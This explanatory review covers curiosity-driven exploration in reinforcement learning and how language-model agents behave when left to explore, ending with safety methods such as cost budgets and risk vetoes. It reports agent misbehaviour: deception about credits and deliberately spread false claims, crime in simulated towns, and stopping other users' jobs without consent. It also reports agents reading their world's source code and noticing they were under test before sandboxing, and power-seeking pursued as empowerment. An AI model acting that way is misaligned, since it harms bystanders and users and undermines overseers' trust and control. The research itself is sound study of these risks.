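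Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to filter out such details. They trained one network to look at two successive pictures and work out which action the agent had taken in between. This network has no use for the leaves, because they move in the same way whatever the agent does. A second network predicted the features that the first one had picked out, and its error became the reward:

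r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next situation, φ(s′) is a list of numbers describing its features, φ̂(s′) is the predicted list, and η sets the scale. The squared double bars mean subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. If the prediction is (1, 2) and the result is (1, 4), the squared error is 4.

With no other reward, the agent got through much of the first level of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues later ran purely curious agents in 54 games and simulations. In 75% of the 48 Atari games, agents using this kind of filter scored more points than agents acting at random. The researchers suggest that game designers lay out their games so that looking for something new also leads to progress, which is not how offices are designed.

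The agents also avoided dying, although the researchers had removed the signal that normally marks the end of a game. Dying sent an agent back to the start, which it could already predict, so it earned little reward there. This kind of caution works only when an accident has a familiar result. An agent with the same reward would have no reason to avoid knocking over a shelf it had never seen fall.

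### The flickering screen

Suppose a television in the maze shows random static. The agent can watch for hours without getting better at predicting the next picture. Its prediction error stays high there but falls elsewhere with practice, so the screen eventually becomes the most rewarding thing in the maze. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem came up almost as soon as Schmidhuber proposed the reward.

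Pathak and colleagues' filter should ignore a television that the agent cannot affect, but it fails if the agent can change the channel. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

An agent can also get trapped without a screen. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, one prediction-error agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random, so near the doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next.

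### Rewarding novelty

That agent was a comparison case in Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, which introduced a reward for novelty, known as RND. Engineers create a network, f, with random settings and never train it. It turns each picture into a list of numbers that mean nothing but are always the same for the same picture. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those lists for the pictures the agent has seen. The reward is the remaining error:

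r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to predict the output of another, which is random and fixed. The trained network predicts well for pictures like those it has trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error is a rough measure of novelty. An agent rewarded for this error gets little reward from a coin toss once it has often seen both heads and tails, even though it still can't predict which will come up. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 400 for agents rewarded for errors in predicting what happens next and 4,753 for an average human player.

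RND does not fully solve the noisy-TV problem, probably because each burst of static is a new picture. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it in a maze where the agent could choose to watch television at any moment, and watching still earned the highest intrinsic rewards. Researchers also still use prediction error. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) used an improved version to outperform both RND and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games hardest to explore.

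Seeking novelty can also lead an agent into danger. Once an RND agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had seen them less often than safe ones. A young rat stops playing when it smells a cat, but this agent could get more reward near the skull than away from it.

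### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's own answer to the noisy TV, also from 1991, was to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself:

r = previous error − current error

Static produces a large error, but watching it for an hour doesn't reduce that error, so the agent gets almost no reward. It also gets none from what it has already mastered. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) illustrates this with a learner that can choose among four activities. It skips one that it can already predict and one that it cannot learn. It practises whichever of the remaining two it is improving at faster, then switches to the other when its progress levels off.

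In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no practical way to compute progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trained a second network to estimate how large the error would have been before the predictor's latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. They measure both on a logarithmic scale, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as much as one from 0.2 to 0.1.

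In one test, the agent drove a simulated car, and the researchers measured the share of possible positions and speeds it visited. In a noisy version, the agent could also take an action that replaced its observations with random numbers.

| Reward | Share visited without noise | Share visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Prediction error with Pathak and colleagues' filter | 90.9% | 12.8% |
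| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Learning progress held up much better against noise, but without noise the prediction-error agent explored more. These are averages of only five runs.

### Rewarding control

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment, which measures how much an agent can influence what happens next. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives a formula for it, which for a single action is:

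E(s) = max I(a; s′ | s)

I is the mutual information between the action a and the next situation s′, which measures, in bits, how much the choice of action determines the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the mutual information is the variety of possible outcomes minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. An agent therefore has high empowerment where it can bring about many different results and predict each one.

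*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) notes that when the result of every action is certain, the agent heads for the place from which it can reach the largest number of different situations. A robot locked in a cupboard with only one possible outcome has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. At a desk where it can reliably produce eight arrangements of objects, it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Static on a screen adds no empowerment, because the robot's actions do not determine what the screen shows.

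Rewarding an agent for control, or "empowerment", causes a different problem. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment was meant to unify drives as different as staying healthy, accumulating money and becoming the leader of a gang. A robot with this reward would gain from holding a master key, even if others needed it.

Engineers can also calculate empowerment for people. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates it for a person whose surroundings a robot is also changing. But engineers still have to decide whose empowerment counts. Simulations in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) show that an AI assistant can reduce a bystander's empowerment while helping its user.

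### A robot in a shared office

A hypothetical robot spends each session on one of three activities. It can stack its own blocks, and practice lowers its prediction error from 1.0 towards 0.1. It can watch a flickering screen, where the error stays at 0.9. Or it can move a colleague's papers. The colleague's reaction is hard to predict, so the error starts at 0.6, and practice lowers it towards 0.3.

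Assume that each session removes half of the error that practice can remove. The error for stacking then falls from 1.0 to 0.55, then to 0.325, and so on. Assume also that the robot correctly estimates the reward for each activity and picks the activity with the highest one.

| Session | Prediction error, screen on | Prediction error, screen off | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
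| 2 | Screen | Papers | Blocks |
| 3 | Screen | Blocks | Papers |
| 4 | Screen | Papers | Blocks |
| 5 | Screen | Papers | Papers |
| 6 | Screen | Papers | Blocks |
| 7 | Screen | Blocks | Papers |
| 8 | Screen | Papers | Blocks |

The prediction-error robot stacks blocks once and then watches the screen for good, because the screen's error of 0.9 is now the largest available. It leaves the colleague alone only because the screen is even harder to predict. If someone switches the screen off, the robot turns to the colleague's papers instead. From session 8 it moves them every time, since their error never falls below 0.3 and the error for the blocks is already down to about 0.21.

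The learning-progress robot never watches the screen. It starts with the blocks, and the first session reduces its error by 0.45. By the third session, stacking the blocks again would reduce its error by only about 0.11, while moving the papers would reduce it by 0.15, so it moves the papers. If the engineers let it rest whenever the expected reduction is less than 0.05, it stops after session 6, having disturbed the colleague twice.

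That is much better than disturbing someone every day, but it may not last. If a new colleague takes over the desk and the error for the papers returns to 0.6, the robot will move them twice more. The same could happen if the first colleague starts reacting differently, such as by hiding the papers. People keep giving the robot something new to learn because, unlike blocks, they don't always behave the same way.

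In practice, a robot has to try an activity before it can estimate its progress at it, so even a robot rewarded for learning progress may move the papers to find out whether there is anything to learn. Either robot treats the colleague's annoyance as one more thing to predict unless it has a constraint on what it may touch.

### Do people attract curious agents?

Pathak and colleagues listed other agents among the unpredictable things that could distract a curious agent. But their filter is meant to keep anything the agent controls, as well as anything that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by another agent. The filter would remove the leaves and probably keep a coworker who reacts when the robot moves something.

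*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with two networks. One learned how the agent's actions affected what it saw, and the other learned to predict the first one's errors. The agent then favoured actions likely to produce large errors. It learned about its own movement first and then turned to objects. The most successful version was close enough to an object to act on it in about 60% of frames, compared with less than 1% for a similar agent that acted at random.

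Haber and colleagues' simulated room contained only the agent and one or two geometric shapes, and they left other beings for future work. Their experiment shows that prediction error can draw an agent to things that are harder to predict than its own movement, but not that agents prefer being around others.

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) included simulated animate characters. Agents with one kind of learning-progress reward looked at these characters much more than agents with other rewards did, mostly early on, and looked less once they could predict what the characters would do. A second version of the reward, which compared the agent's current predictor with the one from a fixed number of steps earlier, often produced no preference for the characters.

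A virtual infant could do more than look. Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, placed it in a room with two balls and a caregiver controlled by a script. If the infant pointed at a ball or at the caregiver for five time steps, the caregiver began to play hide and seek, roll one ball to the infant or throw the other around the room. The infant had no task and no reward for social contact. The researchers recorded how often it set off one of these responses:

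| Infant's reward | Episodes with a caregiver response |
|---|---|
| Novelty (RND) | 91% |
| Uncertainty (disagreement among ten predictors) | 87% |
| Prediction error | 73% |
| Learning progress, compared with a predictor from a fixed number of steps earlier | 42% |
| None (random actions) | 39% |
| Learning progress, compared with a running average of earlier predictors | 14% |

Rewards for novelty, uncertainty and surprise all led the infant to trigger a response from the caregiver more often than an infant acting at random. Infants rewarded for learning progress did so about as often as the random infant, or less often. Pointing at a ball also triggered a response, so these figures do not measure interest in the caregiver itself. The prediction-error infants mostly got the caregiver to roll them a ball, then spent their time knocking it back and forth between their own arms.

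A learning-progress agent may still interact with others when they offer something it can learn. Oudeyer describes an experiment in which a four-legged robot on a play mat had a toy elephant to bite, a hanging toy to hit and a second robot that imitated its sounds. It typically explored the toys first and ended by making sounds at the other robot. Along the way, it tried to hit the other robot, which was out of reach.

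Several common rewards can therefore lead curious agents to seek out others without any social motive, though not all curious agents do so. None of these experiments involved real people or measured harm, and a scripted caregiver, unlike a person, does not tire of fetching a ball. Keeping a curious agent away from everyone could also limit its learning. Doyle and colleagues found that simulated infants with a more attentive caregiver learned to make better predictions about difficult scenes.

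### Children, adults and agents in one game

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared people and agents in Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools, find food and fight off attackers. The researchers analysed data from 26 children, with an average age of about nine, and 24 adults. They explained the controls but gave no goal and showed no score, and let everyone play for up to 20 minutes.

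They also trained agents for a million steps each. One type had a reward for novelty, based partly on RND, and another had a reward for visiting varied situations. A third had a task reward for staying healthy and unlocking the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

Adults explored better than both types of curious agent on every measure, including the share of achievements they unlocked and how much of the map they visited. The task-reward agents also beat the curious agents on most measures, partly because most of the measures counted the same achievements these agents were rewarded for. Still, the results show that the curious agents missed much of what there was to find.

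The agents also needed over 100 times as many interactions as people did to reach similar results. In a game, the extra attempts use only computing time, but in an office each one might involve somebody's papers.

The researchers then asked which intrinsic reward best matched what successful human players did. People who unlocked more achievements had visited a greater variety of situations and had higher empowerment. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest rewarding variety early in exploration and empowerment later, but they did not test this combination because they trained no agents on empowerment.

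The study found no consistent link between achievements and information gain, measured by how new each combination of situation and action was. A player can score highly on this measure by trying every button everywhere, even when most do nothing. An earlier version of the study, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du, Kosoy and colleagues), did report a link, so this result may depend on the details of the analysis.

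Children who more often stated goals aloud, such as "I need meat!", tended to unlock more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). But only ten children talked enough to be included, and confident players may have had more goals to talk about.

### Does curiosity need to be built in?

*AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* argues that capable agents need no special reward for curiosity. Training will teach an agent to explore if exploring helps it earn its ordinary reward, and otherwise the agent is better off not exploring. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but engineers can copy a trained network into a new robot in seconds, and a fleet of robots can pool its experience. Engineers can also train robots in varied simulations and on recordings of people, who have already made many of the mistakes worth learning from.

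The maze experiment seems to contradict this, since the agent without an intrinsic reward never found the goal. But that agent started with no human examples or experience from other agents. The result shows that curiosity helps when rewards are rare and the agent lacks prior knowledge, which is less often the case for a large modern model. The argument is weaker for facts that no dataset contains, such as how a particular colleague arranges a desk. A robot may have to learn these on the spot, although it could also ask.

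Leaving out the intrinsic reward would not necessarily make exploration safe. An agent that has learned to explore because exploring helps with its task would stop when there was nothing useful left to find, so it should disturb the colleague less. But it would still move the papers if that helped. The essay also suggests that a fleet of robots could explore by having each one commit to one theory of the world and follow it "until success or destruction". This might be efficient for the fleet, but the people around a robot with a wrong theory would share the consequences.

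Language models are the essay's main example of success without built-in curiosity. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. This training reduces the model's prediction errors, whereas a curious agent earns reward for finding them. The model also does not choose what it reads. Developers then commonly reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Neither stage requires an intrinsic reward. Researchers have experimented with adding novelty bonuses to the later stage, but the leading companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how widely they use them. A language-model agent can explore without an intrinsic reward, as Cloos and colleagues' island agents did.

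## What do language-model agents do when left to explore?

Cloos and colleagues left 13 agents alone on separate, identical simulated islands for 30 hours each, with no task. The agents built towers, drew pictures with blocks and ran experiments, and they learned things that later helped them with tasks. When other researchers put language-model agents into shared settings in 2026, some agents set fire to buildings and stole, and others failed to check whether their joint work was safe.

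### Thirty hours on an island

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic. The island had raised platforms, a tall pillar called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a text list of each object's position, size and colour, but no pictures. It could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. A session began with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

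The island's hourly reset also cleared the agent's conversation, and only a folder of files survived. The agent recorded what had happened in one file and kept facts and techniques for later use in another. The model itself never changed, so the agent could carry over what it learned only through these files.

The agents all started in the same conditions but spent their time quite differently. Agent 9 spelled out its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. After losing the ring in the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat to go with it. Some agents also rested, answering each of a series of automatic messages with a single full stop.

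### Did the agents need to be told to be curious?

The researchers ran five more agents with much shorter instructions and without the file that described the agents as curious, to see how much the file mattered. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

Changing the model made a bigger difference. Five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. All ten had the curiosity file, yet they did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and as a group they spent more time resting or working on their files.

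Telling an agent to be curious was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for varied exploration. Omitting the word "curious" from an agent's instructions is not a reliable way to make it leave things alone.

The set-up also kept the agents busy. Cloos and colleagues reset the sessions every hour because agents that ran for longer became less active and often fell into idle loops. Each time an agent tried to stop, it got another message, whereas an animal can stop playing when it wants. This weakens the case that the agents' activity was voluntary, which is one of Burghardt's criteria for play.

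### How the researchers scored play

To compare models, the researchers had another language model, Claude Opus 5, read the records and rate episodes from 0 to 100 on each of the four signatures of play. Examples of human play anchored the scale. For self-made rules, a person who just moves a ball to a target scores 0, and one who insists that the ball bounce exactly three times first scores 50. Words alone did not count, so an agent that called a cube a monument also had to treat it as one to score points.

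Over ten hours, agents running on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as much on each signature as agents running on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. The scores were totals, so an agent could raise them by playing more often or more elaborately.

In a separate analysis, a language model catalogued 682 play episodes in 23 runs. The average was about 38 per run for Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5. An episode counted if it showed any one of the four signatures. A biologist would probably count fewer, because Burghardt requires play to meet all five of his criteria.

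Some episodes are hard to dismiss, though. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, although nobody had asked it to and no score depended on the result. It recorded ten perfect cycles and built a monument to its achievement. It then tried 50 cycles, which the program finished in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so the agent realised that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks just after letting go of them. It withdrew its record and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

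The agents may still have been imitating people, since the human writing that language models learn from is full of memorials and made-up games. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the agents learned new facts about a world they had never seen. That is a good answer for the experiments but a weaker one for the make-believe, because an agent could copy the idea of a memorial from human stories and still build it out of unfamiliar cubes.

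### What the agents learned

To test for learning, the researchers gave the 13 agents specific goals, with an hour for each on a fresh island, and compared them with 13 agents that used the same model but had empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 62% succeeded | 15% succeeded |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
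| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The island starts with only enough cubes for two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to create new cubes by throwing the rock hard enough. The researchers hid this trick, and almost all the agents found it.

The researchers then edited some of the memory files to check that the notes were responsible for the improvement. When they deleted every mention of the rock trick from Agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. This is strong evidence that the agent was using that note. But they edited the files of only three selected agents, so the experiment does not show how much each kind of note matters in general.

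Some notes were wrong. Agent 7 had recorded that it could not stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this note, its tallest towers got taller. Agent 12 had noted as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised its future self not to spend time on it. It never got onto a platform, though other agents climbed them repeatedly. It had fallen into a learning trap, like most of the adults in Liquin and Gopnik's game. If an agent wrongly noted that something was harmless, the mistake could be more dangerous, because the agent might act on it for hours before finding out.

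Six agents also discovered something the designers did not know. A block thrown during a jump goes much higher than one thrown from the ground. Agent 1 noticed the extra height and guessed that the block was picking up some of its own upward speed. If so, a throw on the way down should go lower than a throw from a standstill, and the agent predicted this before trying it. The block reached a height of 32.2 when thrown on the way up, 19.6 from a standstill and 16.3 on the way down. The island's code confirms the explanation:

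block's velocity = throw velocity + 6 upwards + 0.35 × agent's velocity

The designers had not asked for the last term. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, added it while writing the island's code. This was a pleasant surprise on the island, but a feature that the designers of a company's server don't know about may be a security hole, and an agent that tries everything has a good chance of finding it.

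### What the island could not test

Before Cloos and colleagues put their agents in a sandbox, some agents read the source code of their world, or came across other runs of the experiment and started interacting with them. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began taking notes on what it was testing. The sandbox solved these problems. The runs before it were the closest the study came to a shared environment, and they give no reason to think that a curious agent will keep to its own area.

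The main runs could not test whether an agent would hold back for someone else's sake, because there was nobody to disturb, the hourly reset undid any damage, and the scoring instructions did not cover restraint. The study is therefore good evidence that these agents show play-like behavior, but it does not show that they limit it as animals do when they play with each other.

The island's software already allows several agents in one world, so a simple test would be to add a second agent that needs the same twelve cubes. The first agent might leave the second's half-built tower alone, ask before taking a cube, or knock the tower down to see what happens.

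Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that chooses its own activities may follow instructions less reliably and be harder to oversee. They think it should behave like a child who plays when the setting is appropriate and otherwise follows instructions, and they want extra monitoring and containment while it plays. Their proposal leaves open how the agent would tell when play is appropriate.

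### Agents in company

Three other studies put language-model agents in shared settings. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed groups of ten agents in simulated towns. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) had agents work for different users who needed the same limited resource. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had teams of agents write software and business proposals. Only the agents in the towns had been told to explore, and they also had other concerns.

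| Setting | What the agents were acting on | Who shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Island | An instruction to be curious, except in five runs | Nobody |
| Simulated towns | Instructions to explore, a role, and a need for energy | Nine other agents |
| Shared resources | A task from each agent's own user | Other users' agents |
| Teams | Part of a joint task | Teammates |

### Crime in a simulated town

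Emergence AI built five identical towns and ran each for 15 days. In four of them all ten agents used the same model, and in the fifth they used a mixture. Fortune (2026) reported that agents running on xAI's Grok model had committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and count punches, thefts and arson.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Buildings that at least three agents visited |
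|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 94% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 24% |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 | 100% |

The agents' instructions encouraged them to explore every landmark and described scientific discovery as the town's richest calling. In that sense, the agents were partly curiosity-driven. But their energy drained constantly, and their instructions included the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". Recharging cost credits, which agents had to win from the others or get some other way, such as by stealing.

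Some instructions came close to suggesting violence. Agents also needed influence, and their instructions listed asserting dominance, for example by punching someone, as one way to gain it. The same passage described violence as criminal. The town's "conflict mediator" had orders to create conflict. The description of the arson command reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a language model could easily take as an invitation to play that part.

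These conditions were nearly the opposite of Burghardt's relaxed field. The reference to survival in Live Science's headline, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, is fair. Every town combined curiosity, scarcity and assigned roles, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of curiosity from those of the other two. A better test would be to run the same towns with unlimited energy, much as Siviy and Panksepp compared hungry rats with fed ones.

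The results suggest that agents can explore without being destructive. The Claude agents visited nearly as many buildings as the Gemini agents but committed no crimes. The towns differed only in the model, so the model probably accounts for much of the difference in behavior. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found the same general pattern, but they report detailed figures from only one run of each. They also used the companies' cheaper models, which newer ones have since replaced.

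The Claude agents' town had no crime, but it had the most confirmed cases of deception of any town. In 18 cases, an agent told another that it had run out of credits and needed help when the town's records showed that it still had some.

Claude agents also ran two experiments in which they spread claims they knew to be false to see how other agents would react. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether to count these as violations. The scientific motive makes little difference to the bystanders who read the false claims, and a count of punches, thefts and fires would not include what happened to them.

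Some agents may have behaved differently because of the agents around them. In the mixed town, Flora, a Gemini agent, twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. Kade's threat and two thefts, out of more than 8,000 actions by the town's two Claude agents, are thin evidence for this. The change was larger for the Grok agents, whose violations fell from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, but the mixed-town figure comes from only three agents.

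### Sharing a budget

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents with ordinary jobs. They created 77 scenarios, across four kinds of setting, in which several users wanted more of something than was available, such as computing time or clinic appointments. They compared a single coordinator agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The teams did worse overall in all four kinds of setting.

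In one setting, 4 to 16 agents acting as researchers shared an overnight budget for running jobs on an AI model. Although the agents could message each other, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved only 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator. In larger teams, a smaller share of agents ever acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

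Other agents were too forceful. Those running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results, so a designer who looked only at those results would reward it. Another Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

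Messages often arrived too late. In a setting where agents placed group orders and bookings, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had the message in view only about half to two thirds of the time. The order met the request in 56–68% of cases when the agent had the message in view, compared with 19–36% when it did not.

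Play signals avoid this problem because partners are usually face to face and react within moments. A dog sees a play bow before it decides what to do next, but an agent can finish acting before reading a message that has already arrived. One test blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. When orders that had previously gone wrong were rerun with Opus 5, 73% came out right with the block, compared with 46% without it. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order made almost no difference, although a lead agent helped a great deal when the agents were sharing a budget.

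### Who checks for harm?

Srinivasan and colleagues studied cases where the harm would fall on people outside the team. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers measured how the agents balanced the two aims when one agent did all the work and when a manager divided it among eight programmers.

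With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

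The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

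Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work. Naming one agent as safety lead helped more. That agent was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of what the system had to do to be safe.

The teams of software agents mostly needed an explicit assignment to keep watch, whereas adult squirrel monkeys did so while the young played. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably get the teams to keep watch.

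These teams had assigned tasks, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to curious agents. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that their agents overlooked harm partly because they kept to their own part of the work, as good instruction-followers should. A curious agent might look further and find the fault that the others missed. But it might then leave the fault alone, because learning what a program does to patients satisfies curiosity whether or not anyone fixes the program.

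## Can an agent's exploration be made to depend on risk?

Young rats stop playing when they smell a cat, and they stay wary in the same place for days. A robot rewarded for learning will not become cautious like this unless its designers give it some measure of danger. One common approach is to track the harm the agent causes and limit how much is allowed.

### A budget for harm

Engineers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. The agent collects rewards as usual, but it also runs up costs, and the costs have a limit. For a curiosity-driven agent, the problem is:

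maximise the expected total of (task reward + β × intrinsic reward)

subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

As before, β sets how much curiosity counts. The budget is d, and "expected" means averaged over possible outcomes. The engineers define the costs, such as 1 for each collision.

Most learning methods can maximise only a single number. *SHAPO* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to combine the two totals using a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

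score = expected total reward − λ × (expected total cost − d)

The multiplier works as a price on harm. Training raises it when the agent goes over budget and lowers it when the agent stays under:

new λ = old λ + step size × (observed cost − d), but never below 0

The office robot shows what the price does. It has no task, and in the learning-progress version it earned 0.15 the first time it moved a colleague's papers and would earn 0.075 the second time. It rests when nothing offers at least 0.05. Suppose that each disturbance now costs 1, so the robot subtracts λ from the reward for moving the papers:

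| Multiplier (λ) | Times the robot moves the papers |
|---|---|
| 0.025 or less | 2 |
| More than 0.025, up to 0.10 | 1 |
| More than 0.10 | 0 |

The prediction-error robot needs a much higher multiplier. With the screen off, its reward for the papers starts at 0.6, while its reward for the blocks falls towards 0.1, so it leaves the papers alone for good only if λ is at least 0.5. A multiplier that works with one intrinsic reward may therefore be far too low for another.

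Letting λ adjust itself saves the engineers from guessing the right penalty, but the robot's caution then fades at a rate that depends on the disturbance budget and the step size, whether or not the colleague still minds. Suppose the learning-progress robot has a budget of one disturbance in ten sessions (d = 0.1 per session), with a step size of 0.1 and λ starting at 0. The robot moves the papers in session 3, and λ rises to 0.09. It then falls by 0.01 after every quiet session, reaching 0.02 by session 11, when the robot moves the papers again.

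A penalty for risk also differs from a strict limit on it. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026), a paper on robots that explore hazardous places, compares its own method with both. With the limit, the robot picks the most informative route among those whose risk is below a set level. With the penalty, it maximises information minus a multiple of the risk, so enough information can justify any risk. If λ were fixed at 0.11, the office robot would leave the papers alone but would still take apart a colleague's new gadget if it expected a reward of 0.2 for doing so.

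### Vetoing an action before it happens

A multiplier changes an agent's habits over many trials, but it cannot stop a particular bad action. For that, engineers can train a separate network to estimate the risk of each action before the agent takes it. An early example, *Recovery RL* (2020), defines risk step by step:

risk = 1 if the agent breaks a safety limit now; otherwise γ × expected risk at the next step

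The number γ is slightly below 1, so distant dangers count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent is certain to break the limit three steps from now, the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. When the risk is too high, a recovery policy takes over. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and this one steers the agent away from danger.)

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the task policy and the recovery policy sometimes work against each other at the border of the risky zone. The recovery policy moves the agent out, and the task policy may then steer it straight back in.

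Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built a more recent version for cars. Their system predicts a few steps ahead and calculates a number that they call fear:

fear = w × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − w) × uncertainty of the prediction

The engineers choose a value of w between 0 and 1. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert controller briefly takes over, and the system learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, but in the traffic tests it was another trained program.

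The threshold changes with the car's curiosity, which Hu and colleagues measure as prediction error, as Pathak and colleagues did. A robot rewarded for surprise seeks out situations it predicts poorly, but in this system poor predictions lower the threshold, so the car hands over control sooner when it is somewhere unfamiliar.

The researchers tested the system in simulations based on recorded traffic. They also made a more dangerous version of each scene, for example by having another car cut in suddenly. These are the collision rates in 100 scenes that the systems had not trained on:

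| System | Ordinary traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| Earlier method with a learned safety signal | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 8.8% | 13.2% |

The new system drove only slightly more slowly than the others, so lower speed alone does not explain how it avoided collisions. But the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the moving threshold, because the system also learned from an expert.

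### Planning for the worst case

A risk estimate is least reliable where the agent has little experience, and a curious agent seeks out those situations. One answer is pessimism, which means the agent assumes the worst when it is unsure.

Suppose the office robot has three models of what will happen if it moves the papers, and they predict harm of 0, 0.2 and 1. The average is 0.4, which is within a limit of 0.5, but a pessimistic robot uses the highest prediction and so leaves the papers where they are.

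*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combined this pessimism with curiosity. The agent earned an intrinsic reward for going where its models were uncertain, but it could choose only plans that stayed within the safety budget under the most pessimistic model. In two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, it incurred no safety penalties while learning. A version that used the average prediction broke the safety limits, as did a curious agent that planned without them. The pessimistic agent's caution lowered its final reward.

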